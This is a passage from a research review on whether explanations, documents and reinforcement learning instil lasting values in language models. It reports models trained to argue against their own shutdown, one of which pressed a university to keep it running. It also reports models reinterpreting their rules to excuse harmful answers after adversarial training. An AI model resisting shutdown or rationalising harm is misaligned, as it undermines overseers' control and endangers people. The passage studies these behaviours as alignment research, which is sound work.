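They also tried replacing the relevant sentence with one that had nothing to do with boxes: "This is one question from a larger set of problems." The model then boxed 62.5% of its answers on new subjects. The relevant sentence had raised the rate by 84 percentage points, and the irrelevant one raised it by 52, over 60% as much. If they had compared only examples with and without the relevant sentence, the whole gain would have seemed to come from its meaning.

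De la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain the 62.5%. They suggest that the word "problems" and the rest of the sentence may encourage the model to treat any question as an exercise with a formatted answer, in which case the sentence is not neutral. Another sentence, "I always put my full effort into every question", led to 44.5%, and several blander ones led to between 21.5% and 24.7%. Depending on which of these sentences is the fairest comparison, the meaning of the original sentence accounted for between 32 and 73 points.

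No other sentence came close to 94.5%, so the meaning did matter. But the result raises doubt about whether ethical reasons reduced misconduct in the larger study because of their content. To show that, Anthropic would need to compare them with explanations of similar length on an irrelevant theme, and Kutasov and colleagues list no such control among their instructions.

### The same recommendation with different reasons

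De la Fuente and Conmy also tested two traits that look more like values. For concern about animals, they had GPT-4.1 answer 500 everyday questions on subjects such as food, pests and pets, several times each. The model then rewrote each answer to make the moral reasoning more explicit, and produced a "stripped" version that kept the recommendation but replaced the moral reasons with practical ones.

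For example, one user asks if there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider instead of moving it outside. The rewritten answer says that spiders may have morally relevant experiences, so harming them needs a strong justification. The stripped answer also recommends moving the spider, but because doing so is simple and avoids a mess.

The researchers fine-tuned a small model on each version and tested it on 200 new questions. A judge model scored how much concern for animals each answer expressed. Models trained on the original or rewritten answers scored higher than the model trained on the stripped ones. These higher-scoring models did not bring up animals when answering questions about programming, where the subject would have been out of place.

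This comparison is better controlled than Anthropic's because the recommendations stay the same. It shows that the kind of reason given in the examples affects what a model learns, but not that giving reasons works better than giving none, since the stripped answers have reasons too. It also provides little evidence about how the model would act. The stripped answers never mention suffering, so a model trained on them would learn not to mention it, and the judge would give it a low score even if it still recommended sparing the spider. A divergence test could ask about an animal that is cheaper and cleaner to kill than to spare.

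The second trait was self-preservation. The researchers trained models to argue against being shut down or replaced, then tested them in 36 simulated conversations. The model trained on the rewritten answers resisted most strongly. In one conversation, it played a university help-desk assistant while the university was changing systems, and it repeatedly recommended that the university keep it running, although the user had asked only for a short note. The stripped answers are an even weaker control here. They leave out the first-person wish to continue but still include arguments that shutting the system down would lose useful knowledge and disrupt users' work, so the experiment compares two kinds of argument for the same conclusion.

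Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closer to comparing the same rule with and without a reason. They wrote three constitutions for the open model gpt-oss-20b. All three contained the same five rules, which included avoiding harm and never cheating on an evaluation. In one constitution, they gave no reasons. In another, they wrote that the model must follow the rules because the constitution assigned them. In the third, they derived the other rules from one of the five, which was to favour America. For example, they wrote that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

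The models learned these reasons well enough to repeat them. When asked to explain a choice, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. But the three models behaved similarly on tests of honesty and misconduct, and later training that rewarded harmful answers affected them about equally.

National advantage is an odd reason for not harming people, and a model that accepted it might make an exception whenever harm would help America. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about explanations that appeal to ethics. Khursheed and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which explaining the values behind a set of rules did help, by making a model less likely to reinterpret its rules to excuse breaking them.

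Adding rationales can also make a model slightly worse at prediction. In *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026), a model had to pick answers that fitted particular values. It scored 0.759 after training with short rationales and 0.776 after training on the answers alone. Another language model had written the rationales to fit answers that were already fixed, so the rationales may have added little information.

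Rewarding good behaviour is an alternative way to make values carry over to new cases. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small number of realistic conversations into a model's reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, without first training the model on documents about how it should behave. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests, many of them on subjects unlike those in the conversations. Even rewarding the traits only in conversations about health reduced deception and cheating elsewhere. Explanations may still have contributed, because one rewarded trait was the ability to explain one's thinking.

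### Whether the values last

Companies usually train a model in several stages, so a value it acquires at one stage has to survive the next. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by applying reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on constitutional documents. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth, and their behaviour continued to improve. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

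After training models on their constitutions, Khursheed and colleagues tried to undo the effect by rewarding the models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Halfway through this second stage, the models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original gpt-oss-20b. By the end, there was almost no difference. Harmful answers increased just as slowly in a model that had never learned the rule against harm, so that rule did not cause the delay.

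The training on constitutions did affect how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers. The models had evidently kept some knowledge of their rules, but they used it to justify what the new training rewarded.

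A value can also fade during later training that has nothing to do with it. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had trained to apply a philosophy of impermanence. That training had made both versions less likely to harm people to protect themselves. One version was trained only on example answers, and the other was first trained on documents about the philosophy. After further training on ordinary questions, the first lost as much as 88% of the improvement and the second at most 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

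Jagadeesh and colleagues report that rewarded traits can persist even under hostile training. When they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the model with the rewarded traits deteriorated much less on subjects other than health. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the protection may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

The most detailed evidence about a single value comes from two studies of compassion for animals. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) compared training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on documents with training it on question-and-answer pairs. The documents described institutions that took animal welfare into account and got better results, without saying that anyone ought to care about animals. The researchers then gave each model questions in which animals' interests were at stake, such as dilemmas about farming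 or wildlife, and a judge model scored the answers.

The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text (5.12 million tokens against 0.19 million), so their form may not explain the gap. After further training on 2,500 ordinary examples unrelated to animals, the models scored 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, which is not a significant difference.

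In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested whether the subject of the later training matters. They started with a Llama model that had trained on 3,000 documents about compassion and scored 60.2% on a newer version of the test. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness lowered the score to 35.7%. Fine-tuning on 5,000 programming examples produced a score of 65.2%, not significantly different from the starting score.

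One question came from a farmer considering culling the wild horses on his land. The model trained on helpfulness recommended culling and fencing and gave a price per head. The model trained on programming also suggested culling, but it discussed the ethics and offered fertility control and relocation as alternatives. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both affect how a model answers requests for advice, whereas programming has little to do with helpfulness or compassion.

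The helpfulness examples were also of uneven quality, and some of the model's answers were garbled after training on them. Its score on control questions, which test whether a model avoids showing concern for things that cannot suffer, fell from 56% to 22%. Some of the lost compassion may reflect a general decline. The study covered only two subjects, so it cannot show whether programming is unusually safe or helpfulness unusually harmful.

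Reinforcement learning weakened the value even when the training was on programming. On the same questions, the score fell significantly from its starting level, to 30.3% after training on programming and 15.4% after training on helpfulness, with only 1,500 examples each. The two runs used different reward models, so the subject alone may not explain the gap.
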